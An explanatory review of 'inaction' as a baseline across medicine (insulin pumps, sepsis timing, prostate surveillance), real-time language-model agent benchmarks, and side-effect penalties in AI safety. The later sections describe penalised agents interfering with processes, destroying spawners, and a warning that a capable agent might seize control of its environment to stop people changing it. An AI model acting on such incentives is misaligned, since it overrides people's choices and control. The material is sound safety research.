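The inaction policy depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the algorithm, switching it off soon leads to a steady dose of insulin, but if the agent is the whole device, switching it off leads to no insulin. A designer who writes the algorithm's no-op as "dose = 0" has therefore modelled switching off the whole device instead of the algorithm.

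A badly set basal rate can leave a patient with persistently low or high glucose, and insulin needs often differ from the expected daily pattern. Basal insulin also makes up only about 30 to 50 per cent of what people with type 1 diabetes use in a day, so patients still have to dose for their meals. The Austrian Diabetes Association's position paper, *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, recommends the same fallback because it keeps insulin flowing and lowers the risk of ketoacidosis. But it advises frequent glucose checks in this mode, since nothing automatically raises or lowers the dose.

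### A six-hour wait in sepsis

*Sepsis* is a reaction to an infection that damages the patient's own organs. The usual treatment includes antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria, and doctors start them before they know which bacterium, if any, is responsible.

New York State began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013, which produced unusually large records of how long patients waited for treatment. *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) analysed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. Each protocol required hospitals to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and give antibiotics within three hours. The median patient received antibiotics after 0.95 hours, and 22.8 per cent of patients died in hospital.

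After adjusting for age, other illnesses, severity and several other factors, Seymour and colleagues found that each hour's delay in antibiotics went with 1.04 times the odds of death (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.06). Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so they have to be converted before they say anything about a patient's risk. Starting from the average risk of 22.8 per cent, a further wait of six hours gives

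odds before the wait = 0.228 / 0.772 = 0.295

odds after six hours = 0.295 × 1.04⁶ = 0.374

risk after six hours = 0.374 / 1.374 = 27.2 per cent

That is 44 more deaths per 1,000 patients, or 33 to 67 across the confidence interval. The first hour accounts for about 7 of them. Seymour and colleagues' own estimate is similar, with mortality about 3 percentage points higher when all three steps were completed at six hours than when they were completed within the first hour.

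Waiting for certainty would often take much longer than six hours. Blood cultures commonly take a day or more, and only 29.5 per cent of these patients had a positive one. An agent that gave antibiotics only after a positive culture would never give them to most of these patients.

The calculation assumes that the delay caused the extra deaths, which records alone cannot establish. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which can hide the harm of waiting or even make waiting look safer. In the Norwegian study of 1,559 patients, *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, 13.6 per cent of those who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who received them after two to three hours. This difference does not show that early antibiotics raise the risk of death. The New York analysis adjusts for severity, but only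 as far as hospitals recorded it. Seymour and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could undo their result only if it were at least twice as common among patients who waited an hour longer and also multiplied the odds of death by more than 1.35.

Estimates of the effect vary in other studies. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* cites a 2006 estimate that mortality in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, rises by 7.6 per cent for every untreated hour, but also cites several studies that found no link with delay. An earlier meta-analysis of 11 observational studies found no significant benefit from antibiotics within three hours, though its odds ratio was about the same as in New York, with much greater uncertainty. Patients with low blood pressure or high lactate also receive a large dose of intravenous fluid, and the New York records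 showed no association between delays in giving it and death. That may be because sicker patients get fluids sooner, or because rapid fluids harm some patients.

The main New York analysis also leaves out the time before staff began the protocol, although a version that counted from arrival gave similar results. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, a study of patients from 2019 to 2024, separates the time until a doctor orders treatment from the time between the order and the patient receiving it. An agent that hesitates over a diagnosis lengthens the first interval. Seymour and colleagues excluded patients whose three steps took longer than 12 hours, so their odds ratio applies to late treatment, and extending it to an agent that never treats would be guesswork.

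### Prostate cancer: waiting with a schedule

Localized prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the prostate, often grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else. Surgery can damage sexual function and continence, and radiotherapy can damage sexual and bowel function. There is therefore a real case for leaving the cancer alone, which the British ProtecT trial tested.

Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report results, after a median follow-up of 15 years, from a trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Random assignment makes these groups more comparable than those in the sepsis records.

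| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread (metastases) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Started long-term hormone treatment | 12.7% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could easily have been due to chance, and deaths from all causes were similar across the groups. But the cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men as in the other groups, so monitoring did have a medical downside. The trial also had only 45 deaths from prostate cancer, too few to rule out a moderate effect on mortality. Compared with monitoring, surgery could have cut the death rate from prostate cancer by more than two thirds or raised it by more than a third.

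The last row of the table shows why this was not an inaction policy. Doctors measured each man's blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. PSA is a protein whose level tends to rise as the cancer grows. A rise of 50 per cent within a year, or any concern from the patient or doctor, led to a review that could end in treatment. Within about three years, roughly 30 per cent of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy, often without any evidence that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues attributed these early changes to anxiety. At the end of follow-up, 24.4 per cent of the group were alive and had never been treated for their cancer.

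The rule works because doctors check much more often than the disease changes. If a warning sign is missed in March, the man is tested again within the year, and even after metastases appeared, some men lived for another 10 to 20 years. Most patients seem to have stayed in a recoverable state for years, so a wrong decision to wait could usually be revised. In sepsis, a few hours may matter, so a patient under observation needs almost continuous monitoring. Emergency departments often fail to provide this. In the Norwegian study, only 44.4 per cent of patients received adequate continual monitoring.

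*Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that ProtecT's doctors told the men that their cancer might progress undetected despite the checks and that the chance of a cure might pass. Hamdy and colleagues conclude that surgery and radiotherapy do not easily change the course of lethal prostate cancer. If so, death rates were similar with and without prompt treatment partly because prompt treatment would not have saved many more men.

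A Scandinavian trial did find consistent benefits from early treatment over watchful waiting. Its patients already had symptoms, half had signs of disease outside the prostate, and those who waited had no active surveillance. Because their disease was also more advanced than in ProtecT, the difference between the two trials' results shouldn't be credited entirely to surveillance. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* points out that the ProtecT results don't transfer directly to today's low-risk patients either. More than a third of the men in ProtecT turned out to have had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, and their doctors had no modern MRI scans to guide them.

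### The no-treatment action in hospital records

Some researchers use hospital records to train agents that recommend sepsis treatment. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) set out the usual actions. For each four-hour interval, the agent chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. Level 0 means none is given, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. Each of the 25 possible actions is written as a pair, and (0, 0) means no treatment. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) still uses 25 actions built this way.

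The effect of the apparent no-op (0, 0) depends on the patient. It withdraws the vasopressor from a patient whose blood pressure depends on one, but leaves a patient who has not yet received one without it. Antibiotics and other care continue in either case because the agent does not control them. Choosing (0, 0) also differs from switching off the recommending program, since doctors would then go on treating patients as they see fit. The zero level can also include nonzero doses. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the lowest fluid level runs from 0 to 100 millilitres.

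To decide whether treatment is worthwhile, the agent must estimate what happens without it. Hospital records are a poor source for this estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained agents on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Doctors treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records contain many deaths among treated patients and almost no untreated patients for comparison. The agent infers that an option doctors rarely try may be better than treatments with known bad outcomes. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the same tendency in earlier work and suggests that the cause may be combinations of patient state and treatment that are missing from the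 data.

The standard way to judge a new policy from old records is *importance sampling*. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and weights each one by

w = product over all intervals of [new policy's probability of the action taken / doctors' probability of that action]

For a policy of never treating, the numerator of each fraction is 1 if the patient received no treatment in that interval and 0 otherwise, so a single dose removes the patient from the estimate.

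Suppose doctors give neither drug to 80 per cent of the mildly ill patients and 5 per cent of the severely ill in each interval. If the intervals are independent, 0.8¹³, or about 5.5 per cent, of the mildly ill go entirely untreated over the average stay of 13 intervals. For the severely ill, the share is 0.05¹³, which is effectively zero. The weights are meant to correct this imbalance by counting each rare untreated patient many times over, but they can't if the records contain no untreated patients who were severely ill.

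Gottesman and colleagues found that, under one widely used estimator, never treating appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors', because the untreated patients were at lower risk to begin with. The learned policy was also hard to evaluate because, of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment it recommended. Those patients stayed about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the average patient. Rewarding the agent only at the end, for survival or death, makes evaluation harder because researchers then need a match for the patient's whole course of treatment.

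More data of the same kind would not help much while doctors keep treating the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only decisions that doctors take often enough to evaluate. For a severely ill patient, that rules out (0, 0), so an agent that falls back on (0, 0) when unsure would be choosing the action with the least evidence.

### What language models leave out

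Chatbots built on *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text, can leave an illness untreated if their advice omits a test or drug the patient needs, even though they don't control any drips or pumps. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this could cause harm. Its benchmark has 100 cases based on real questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with altered details that don't change the right advice. Physicians rated whether doing or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, could harm the patient. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

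The current version of Wu and colleagues' study includes tests from 2026 and focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

Part of that share comes from how the benchmark scores answers. An automated grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many omissions concern counselling or follow-up, which a chatbot may not take to be part of the question. Wu and colleagues treat their figures as indicators for these cases, not as rates of injury in real clinics. In a second benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), omissions also scored higher for harm than harmful recommendations did. Across six models, average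 harm scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions, while none exceeded 0.61 for harmful recommendations. Anthropic's model Opus had the lowest omission score, but it also did the scoring.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends doing nothing in every case. Its advice could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any language model they evaluated. In the other 63 per cent, doing nothing could cause milder harm at most. This fits the cases, which are mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient clinics. The same adviser would probably do much worse among emergency patients with sepsis.

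## Deliberation as inaction: language-model agents in worlds that do not wait

A language model can usually take a minute to answer a doctor's question, but one that controls a running system may not have that long. Such an agent reads a description of the situation, writes out its reasoning and only then issues an action. Until the action arrives, the world gets no new input from it, just as if the agent were switched off. Time spent reasoning therefore acts as a no-op, even if the agent never decided to wait, and so does time spent waiting for someone to approve an action or answer a question.

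According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding pause the environment while the model decides, so they don't measure the harm caused by delay. Pausing is reasonable for a coding task, where the files don't change until someone edits them.

If the agent spends L seconds thinking and waiting, and the world takes a step every Δ seconds, the number of steps that pass before its action takes effect is

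k = L / Δ, rounded down

The agent chose its action for state s, but the action takes effect in the state reached by applying the inaction function I k times to s. These states are the same in a static world, but where there is drift, harm can occur during the k idle steps, or the action can come before any harm but no longer fit the situation.

Suppose a 200-litre bath is at 150 litres and filling at 10 litres a minute when the agent texts the owner to ask how long to leave the tap running. "Five more minutes" is the right answer at that moment. But if the reply takes seven minutes to arrive, 20 litres have already spilled onto the floor, and an agent that then leaves the tap on for five more minutes will spill another 50.

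### What happens until the answer arrives

To test agents in a world that changes while they think, researchers have to decide how much time thinking takes. Some measure it in *tokens*, the short pieces of text a language model writes one after another. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, move a game forward one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the agent writes. Counting tokens makes the results independent of the computer, and in their check the count predicted the actual running time almost perfectly. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, use the same method with only 50 to 400 tokens per step.

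Other studies measure time in seconds. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), six types of computer game keep running while the model prepares its answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated smartphone built on Meta's Agents Research Environments platform. It stops the simulation's clock during each response, then moves it forward by the time the response took. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), a model has between 2.1 and 60 seconds to accept or reject a simulated laboratory sample.

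| Test | What happens if the agent has not answered |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | In two games the player keeps moving in the same direction; in a cooking game the cook stands still |
| Schneider and colleagues | The game takes a step with a "null" action |
| Pan and colleagues | The last control stays active, so Mario keeps running |
| Froger and colleagues | The phone's clock runs on, and messages and other events keep arriving |
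| Barazandeh and colleagues | At the deadline, the system rejects the sample |

Mario's running counts as a no-op, since switching the model off for a moment would also leave the last key pressed. Like an insulin pump that keeps its last rate, the game continues to apply a decision that suited an earlier moment. Rejecting a sample is different, because the system removes it from the instrument, which is a fallback action that somebody chose in advance. Laboratories need such actions because some steps can't wait. One reaction that Barazandeh and colleagues cite has to stop after 35 seconds.

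### More reasoning, worse timing

The first results come from 2025 models. Wen and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned at length before making a plan, with its V3, which answered within every step. When each step lasted long enough to generate 32,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.92 out of 1 across three games. Its score fell to 0.77 at 16,000 tokens, 0.11 at 8,000 and 0.05 at 4,000, while V3 stayed at about 0.39 throughout. DeepSeek's service took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens, so R1 was failing even with about that long between steps.

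Stopping R1's reasoning at a token limit did not help. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the model then usually produced no usable action, and its average score was 0.01.

*Gaia2* shows how reasoning length affects a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Its "Execution" tasks require long chains of changes, such as updating many contacts. Its "Time" tasks also depend on acting at the right moment.

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Execution tasks solved | Time tasks solved |
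|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model took to write, GPT-5 on its high setting solved 34.4 per cent of the Time tasks instead of none. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Delay had therefore prevented every success GPT-5 could have had, although it still failed about two thirds of the tasks when its answers were treated as instant. Some tasks also need several actions within a narrow window, and the test allowed the agent only one at a time.

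Some of these tasks require the agent to wait. In one, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab and, if nobody replies within three minutes, orders it itself. Doing nothing becomes a mistake only once three minutes have passed without a reply.

Newer models still have this problem. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that only chooses among listed options and takes about half a second. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six game types. When the games kept running, it scored 1.51 on a 100-point scale of progress, while Jev scored 13.51. In a Snake game that moves every 0.667 seconds, the snake would move 28 times during a 19-second response.

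Much shorter delays can also be fatal. In one recorded game, turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but the model took 0.824 seconds to answer. By then the snake had moved one square down, and the same turn led it into a deadly object. But speed alone did not ensure a high score. The fastest model took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best score, 16.62, came from a model that took 0.82 seconds.

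These comparisons are good evidence that delay itself lowers success, because the model and the tasks stay the same while the timing changes. The size of the effect depends on the pace the researchers chose. If Δ is long enough, every answer arrives within one step and the running world is no harder than the paused one. A score of 1.51 in fast games is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would supervise a tank that takes a day to fill. The scores also don't measure harm, since the worst outcome is a lost game or a missed task on a simulated phone.

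### Failing by inaction and failing by action

Schneider and colleagues distinguish two ways to lose their version of *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road. The model fails by action if the frog hops in front of a car, and by inaction if a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. The second kind of failure can't happen when the game waits for the model to move.

They trained the same small model in three ways and tested each resulting agent on a task it had not practised, a round trip across the road. The first agent learned in a game that paused while it reasoned. The second had to answer within each step, and its reasoning was cut off if it ran over. The third learned in a game that kept running while it reasoned.

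| Agent | Tokens per step | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a paused game | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forced to answer every step | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the clock running | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent from the paused game never chose a fatal move in this test, yet at 50 tokens per step it lost every game. The same choices would have looked flawless in a paused test. Forcing the agent to answer on time removed all deaths by inaction but led to many bad moves, so a simple rule to act instead of waiting does not solve the problem.

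The third agent did best under pressure because it learned when further reasoning was worth the risk. In training, it began with 1,600 tokens per step, and the game gradually sped up. It also received new views of the road while it was reasoning, so it could drop a plan that no longer fitted. Schneider and colleagues tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, in two simple games. They also point out that the method requires control over how fast the world moves during training, which nobody has outside a simulation.

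Another approach is to do the slow thinking before play begins. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections with the game paused and write instructions for Jev to follow later. Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without help from the slower model during play. Jev still fell far short of the reference targets, but this approach avoids having to choose between a good decision and a timely one while the game is running.

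### When the deadline throws away the best answers

A preset fallback can lose more value than the share of late answers suggests, as Barazandeh and colleagues show. In their task, accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny handling penalty. The fallback is to reject, so an answer of "reject" adds nothing even if it arrives on time. The model can add value only by departing from the fallback, and the cases where that was worth most tended to need more thought.

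With a 2.1-second deadline, the answers that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too late in thinking mode would have gained an average of 0.25 points over rejecting, compared with 0.05 for those that arrived in time. Answers that took more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53 on average, but all of them were late.

Anyone who measures punctuality and quality separately will miss this. Suppose half of the answers are on time and the average answer is worth 0.2, which suggests a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision. If the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the real gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. When all answers are valid, the overestimate is

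t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on)

where t is the share that arrives on time and the two v's are the average gains of late and punctual answers. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

In the main experiment, Haiku's thinking mode delivered less than half the value of its fast mode. A repeat with 300 new cases confirmed the overestimate but not this ranking. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well in its fast mode, Barazandeh and colleagues detected no effect of the deadline on the advantage of thinking. The samples are synthetic, and a wrong rejection loses only a good sample, so the experiment doesn't show how much a late answer would harm a real laboratory.

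An agent may not know its own response time. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a model on one processor from 8 to 56, the share of answers generated with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent. The server produced three times as much text in total, but each answer came more slowly. An agent that has worked out how long it can safely wait could still act too late because other people are using the same server.

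### Changes the agent does not notice

To work out how long it can safely wait, an agent also needs to know the environment's dynamics, which can change. If the drift speeds up, as in the unstable plant with faster growth, an agent that doesn't detect the change will wait too long. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models detect when a rule they have learned stops being true.

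The agents handle cases in simulated settings such as health care and manufacturing, choosing one of four interventions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which is best, and the agent can learn it by trying out cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. A different factor replaces one of those in the rule, and the effect of another is reversed. The test is turn-based, so no simulated time passes while the agent thinks.

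Six of the eight models had learned enough of the rule for their scores to fall when it changed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, these six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change. They recovered only partly, ending 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes overall, and in 65.6 per cent of those for GPT-6-Luna.

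Some of these agents may have missed the change because they had never identified the factor that changed. More investigation did not help by itself. When Wang and colleagues made testing compulsory, the agents tried many more cases but scored 2 points lower on average. Within a given model, agents that retested cases from before the change were more likely to recognize the change. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because a different result on an old case is direct evidence that the rule has changed. An agent that pauses to gather more evidence should therefore recheck its earlier results.

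*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) reports a larger drop, but most of it has a different cause. Its benchmark, BACKDROP, gives agents the same office and payment tasks with and without four environmental hazards. Average success across 16 models falls from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent when all four are present. Three of the hazards are misleading messages or records that push the agent towards something the user didn't ask for. These test whom the agent obeys, so the overall drop doesn't measure how well agents cope with a world that changes by itself.

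The fourth hazard has no hostile source. The agent tries to make a change, such as a payment, and gets an error that leaves it unclear whether the change went through. Trying again may pay the bill twice and doing nothing may leave it unpaid, so the agent has to check before it decides. With this hazard alone, the models failed an average of 21.8 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise solve. It made almost no difference to Claude Fable 5.1, whose success rate was 96.6 per cent without the error and 96.2 per cent with it.

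## Measuring change from the starting state: the sushi belt

Agents can also do harm by acting, often in ways unrelated to their task, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Researchers call such unnecessary damage a *side effect*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that a designer could penalize broken vases, but that a room also has walls, electrical sockets and much else to damage, and listing it all may not be feasible.

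A strict rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would save the vase but also forbid the omelette, however much people wanted one. That is why Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(new state; baseline state)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and d is the *deviation measure*, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. If the weight β is too high, the agent does nothing. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna suggests starting with a high β and lowering it until the agent does something useful, though she calls this ad hoc and says one might lower it too far in a single step.

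*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes such a penalty as a rough approximation of what the designer left out of the reward. The penalty relies on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a careless change is more likely to make things worse than better.

### Three ways to put a number on change

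Two of the three common deviation measures use *reachability*, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, and γ is a discount factor that can be as high as 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance no longer matters, and R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state.

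In the three definitions below, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state.

*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

*Relative reachability* measures how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but now can't, or can reach only more slowly. States that have become easier to reach don't count:

d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

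*Attainable utility*, which Alex Turner and his co-authors introduced, replaces single states with a set of reward functions. V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its goal. The measure shows how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed, whether for better or worse:

d = average over all reward functions r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

An example from Krakovna and colleagues shows how these differ. A room contains two vases, each of which the agent can break, so there are four possible states. At the start, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the two states in which that vase is broken. For attainable utility, suppose there are two reward functions, each of which gives 1 for putting flowers in a different vase. With γ = 1 and the intact room as the baseline, the deviations are as follows.

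| What the agent does | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Breaks both vases | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Once an agent with an unreachability penalty has broken one vase, breaking the other adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness in a game where the agent has to push a box out of its way and can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes. Agents with an unreachability penalty took the shortest path and left the box stuck in a corner, while agents with either of the other penalties took a slightly longer path and left the box where they could still move it.

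### Taking the world as found for neutral

The *starting-state baseline* fixes s′ as the state of the world when the agent was switched on. This adopts the first of the four senses of "neutral", an unchanged state. It is also the easiest baseline to use, because the agent only has to remember the starting state, not predict what would have happened without the agent.

This works well in a static world, where every difference from the starting state is the agent's doing. If the world also changes on its own, the agent is penalized for those changes too, and it can often reduce the penalty by preventing them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called this approach "very naive" and warned that such an agent would resist natural processes and the actions of other agents. They also pointed out that whether a world counts as static depends on how the designer describes it. A spinning fan is always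 changing if the state includes the position of its blades, but constant if the state includes only whether the fan is on.

Later writers have mostly agreed. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, examine this baseline first but drop it because they don't think people want that much stagnation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also rejects it because it can penalize changes the agent didn't cause.

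### The dish on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small game to test for this problem. The agent is in a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each action the agent takes. The belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer, who will eat it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square elsewhere in the room. It can go around the dish or step onto the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the game, and there is no penalty for taking steps.

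The task therefore gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi. If it does so only to keep its penalty low, this is *interference*, because the agent is stopping a process it did not start.

Some invented numbers show how relative reachability leads to this. Suppose the game has 100 states, all reachable at the start, and the dish is uneaten in 80 of them. If the agent leaves the dish alone, those 80 become unreachable once the agent can no longer get to the dish in time, and the deviation is 0.8. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, it loses only the states in which the dish is still travelling, say 20, and the deviation is 0.2. With β = 10, the penalty per step is 8 points for leaving the dish alone and 2 for pushing it off. Both routes earn the same 50 points, so the agent chooses the one with the smaller penalty.

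The agents used *tabular Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it after every move. Each agent played 10,000 games, choosing its moves at random at first, then relying more and more on the table, with no random moves in the last 1,000 games. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, kept the one that gave the best behaviour and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They scored the agents on a scale the agents never saw, where 1 means reaching the goal without touching the sushi and 0 means taking it off the belt.

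Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, but close to 1 with either of the two inaction baselines. An inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either since the start or instead of its last action. The customer eats the sushi in both of those cases, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no preference between the two routes and usually happened to leave the dish alone. Adding a penalty meant to make the agent safer made it worse at all eight values of β. Changing only the baseline removed the fault, which shows that the baseline caused it. The game is tiny and was built to expose this fault, so it doesn't show how often interference would happen elsewhere.

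Unreachability avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because of how the game works. The agent can push the dish off the belt but can't put it back where it started, so it can never restore the starting state, and the deviation is 1 whatever it does. A constant penalty favors shorter routes, but both routes are equally long, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that saves the dish. On AXRP, Krakovna calls this an artifact of the small game and says one would normally expect unreachability to cause interference as well. If the agent could carry the dish back to the start of the belt, saving it would keep the starting state reachable, and the agent would again have a reason to take it.

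### The same fault in a larger world

The same problem arises with a much simpler deviation measure than reachability, as Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their test levels are 26-by-26 grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns stay still, while others grow or collapse. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep creating live cells at random. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns and then leave through an exit. It is penalised a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state, and it gets that amount back when the cell returns to that state.

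In levels that begin static, a moderate penalty gave what Wainwright and Eckersley considered a good trade-off between finishing the task and sparing other patterns, though the agents still did a lot of damage. The agents did much worse in levels with spawners, where the random cells produced a large penalty soon after the start. This penalty outweighed the reward for the task and discouraged the agents from starting new levels. In an otherwise empty area with spawners, a penalized agent would destroy the spawners to keep them from creating new patterns. Penalized agents also did more damage to the randomly changing patterns than agents trained without a penalty.

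Destroying the spawners goes further than taking the sushi because it removes the source of change and so lowers the agent's penalty permanently, while an agent that takes one dish still has to deal with the next. In a remark added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna similarly warns that a more capable agent with a remaining incentive to interfere might seek control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from using up options.

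### Keeping options open for later tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that people may want to do other things in the same place afterwards. A broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. They therefore add an *auxiliary reward*, a bonus on top of the task reward, for states from which the agent could still complete many possible future tasks:

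r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all future tasks are equally likely. V_i(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't.

The starting state has no special role in this formula, but the bonus still leads to interference. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it, so the agent gets more reward by taking the sushi away.

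To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents would have completed it. In a deterministic environment, this replaces V_i(s) with the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′), where s′ is the second agent's state. When the second agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for tasks involving the sushi, whatever it does.

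The table shows averages over the last 1,000 games. The *exact* agents calculate the bonus from a full table of states. The others estimate it with a small neural network, which could be used in worlds too large for a table. The reversibility agents are rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state.

| Auxiliary reward | Interference per sushi game | Side effects per vase game |
|---|---|---|
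| None | 0 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy, exact | 1 | 0 |
| Future tasks, baseline policy, exact | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Future tasks, baseline policy, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The baseline policy removed almost all the interference without leading the agents to break more vases. Reversibility again avoids interference only because the agent can't restore the starting state. In this version of the sushi game, interfering requires a longer route, so the agents without a baseline policy spent extra time taking the dish. Krakovna and colleagues had set β as high as they could while the agents still completed their task, and the detour might not have been worthwhile at a lower value.

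### What counts as an incentive to interfere

The 2020 paper also turns interference into a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent earns only the auxiliary reward. Let W(π) be the total discounted auxiliary reward it can expect from the starting state if it follows policy π. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy π_int does better than the baseline policy π′:

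W(π_int) > W(π′)

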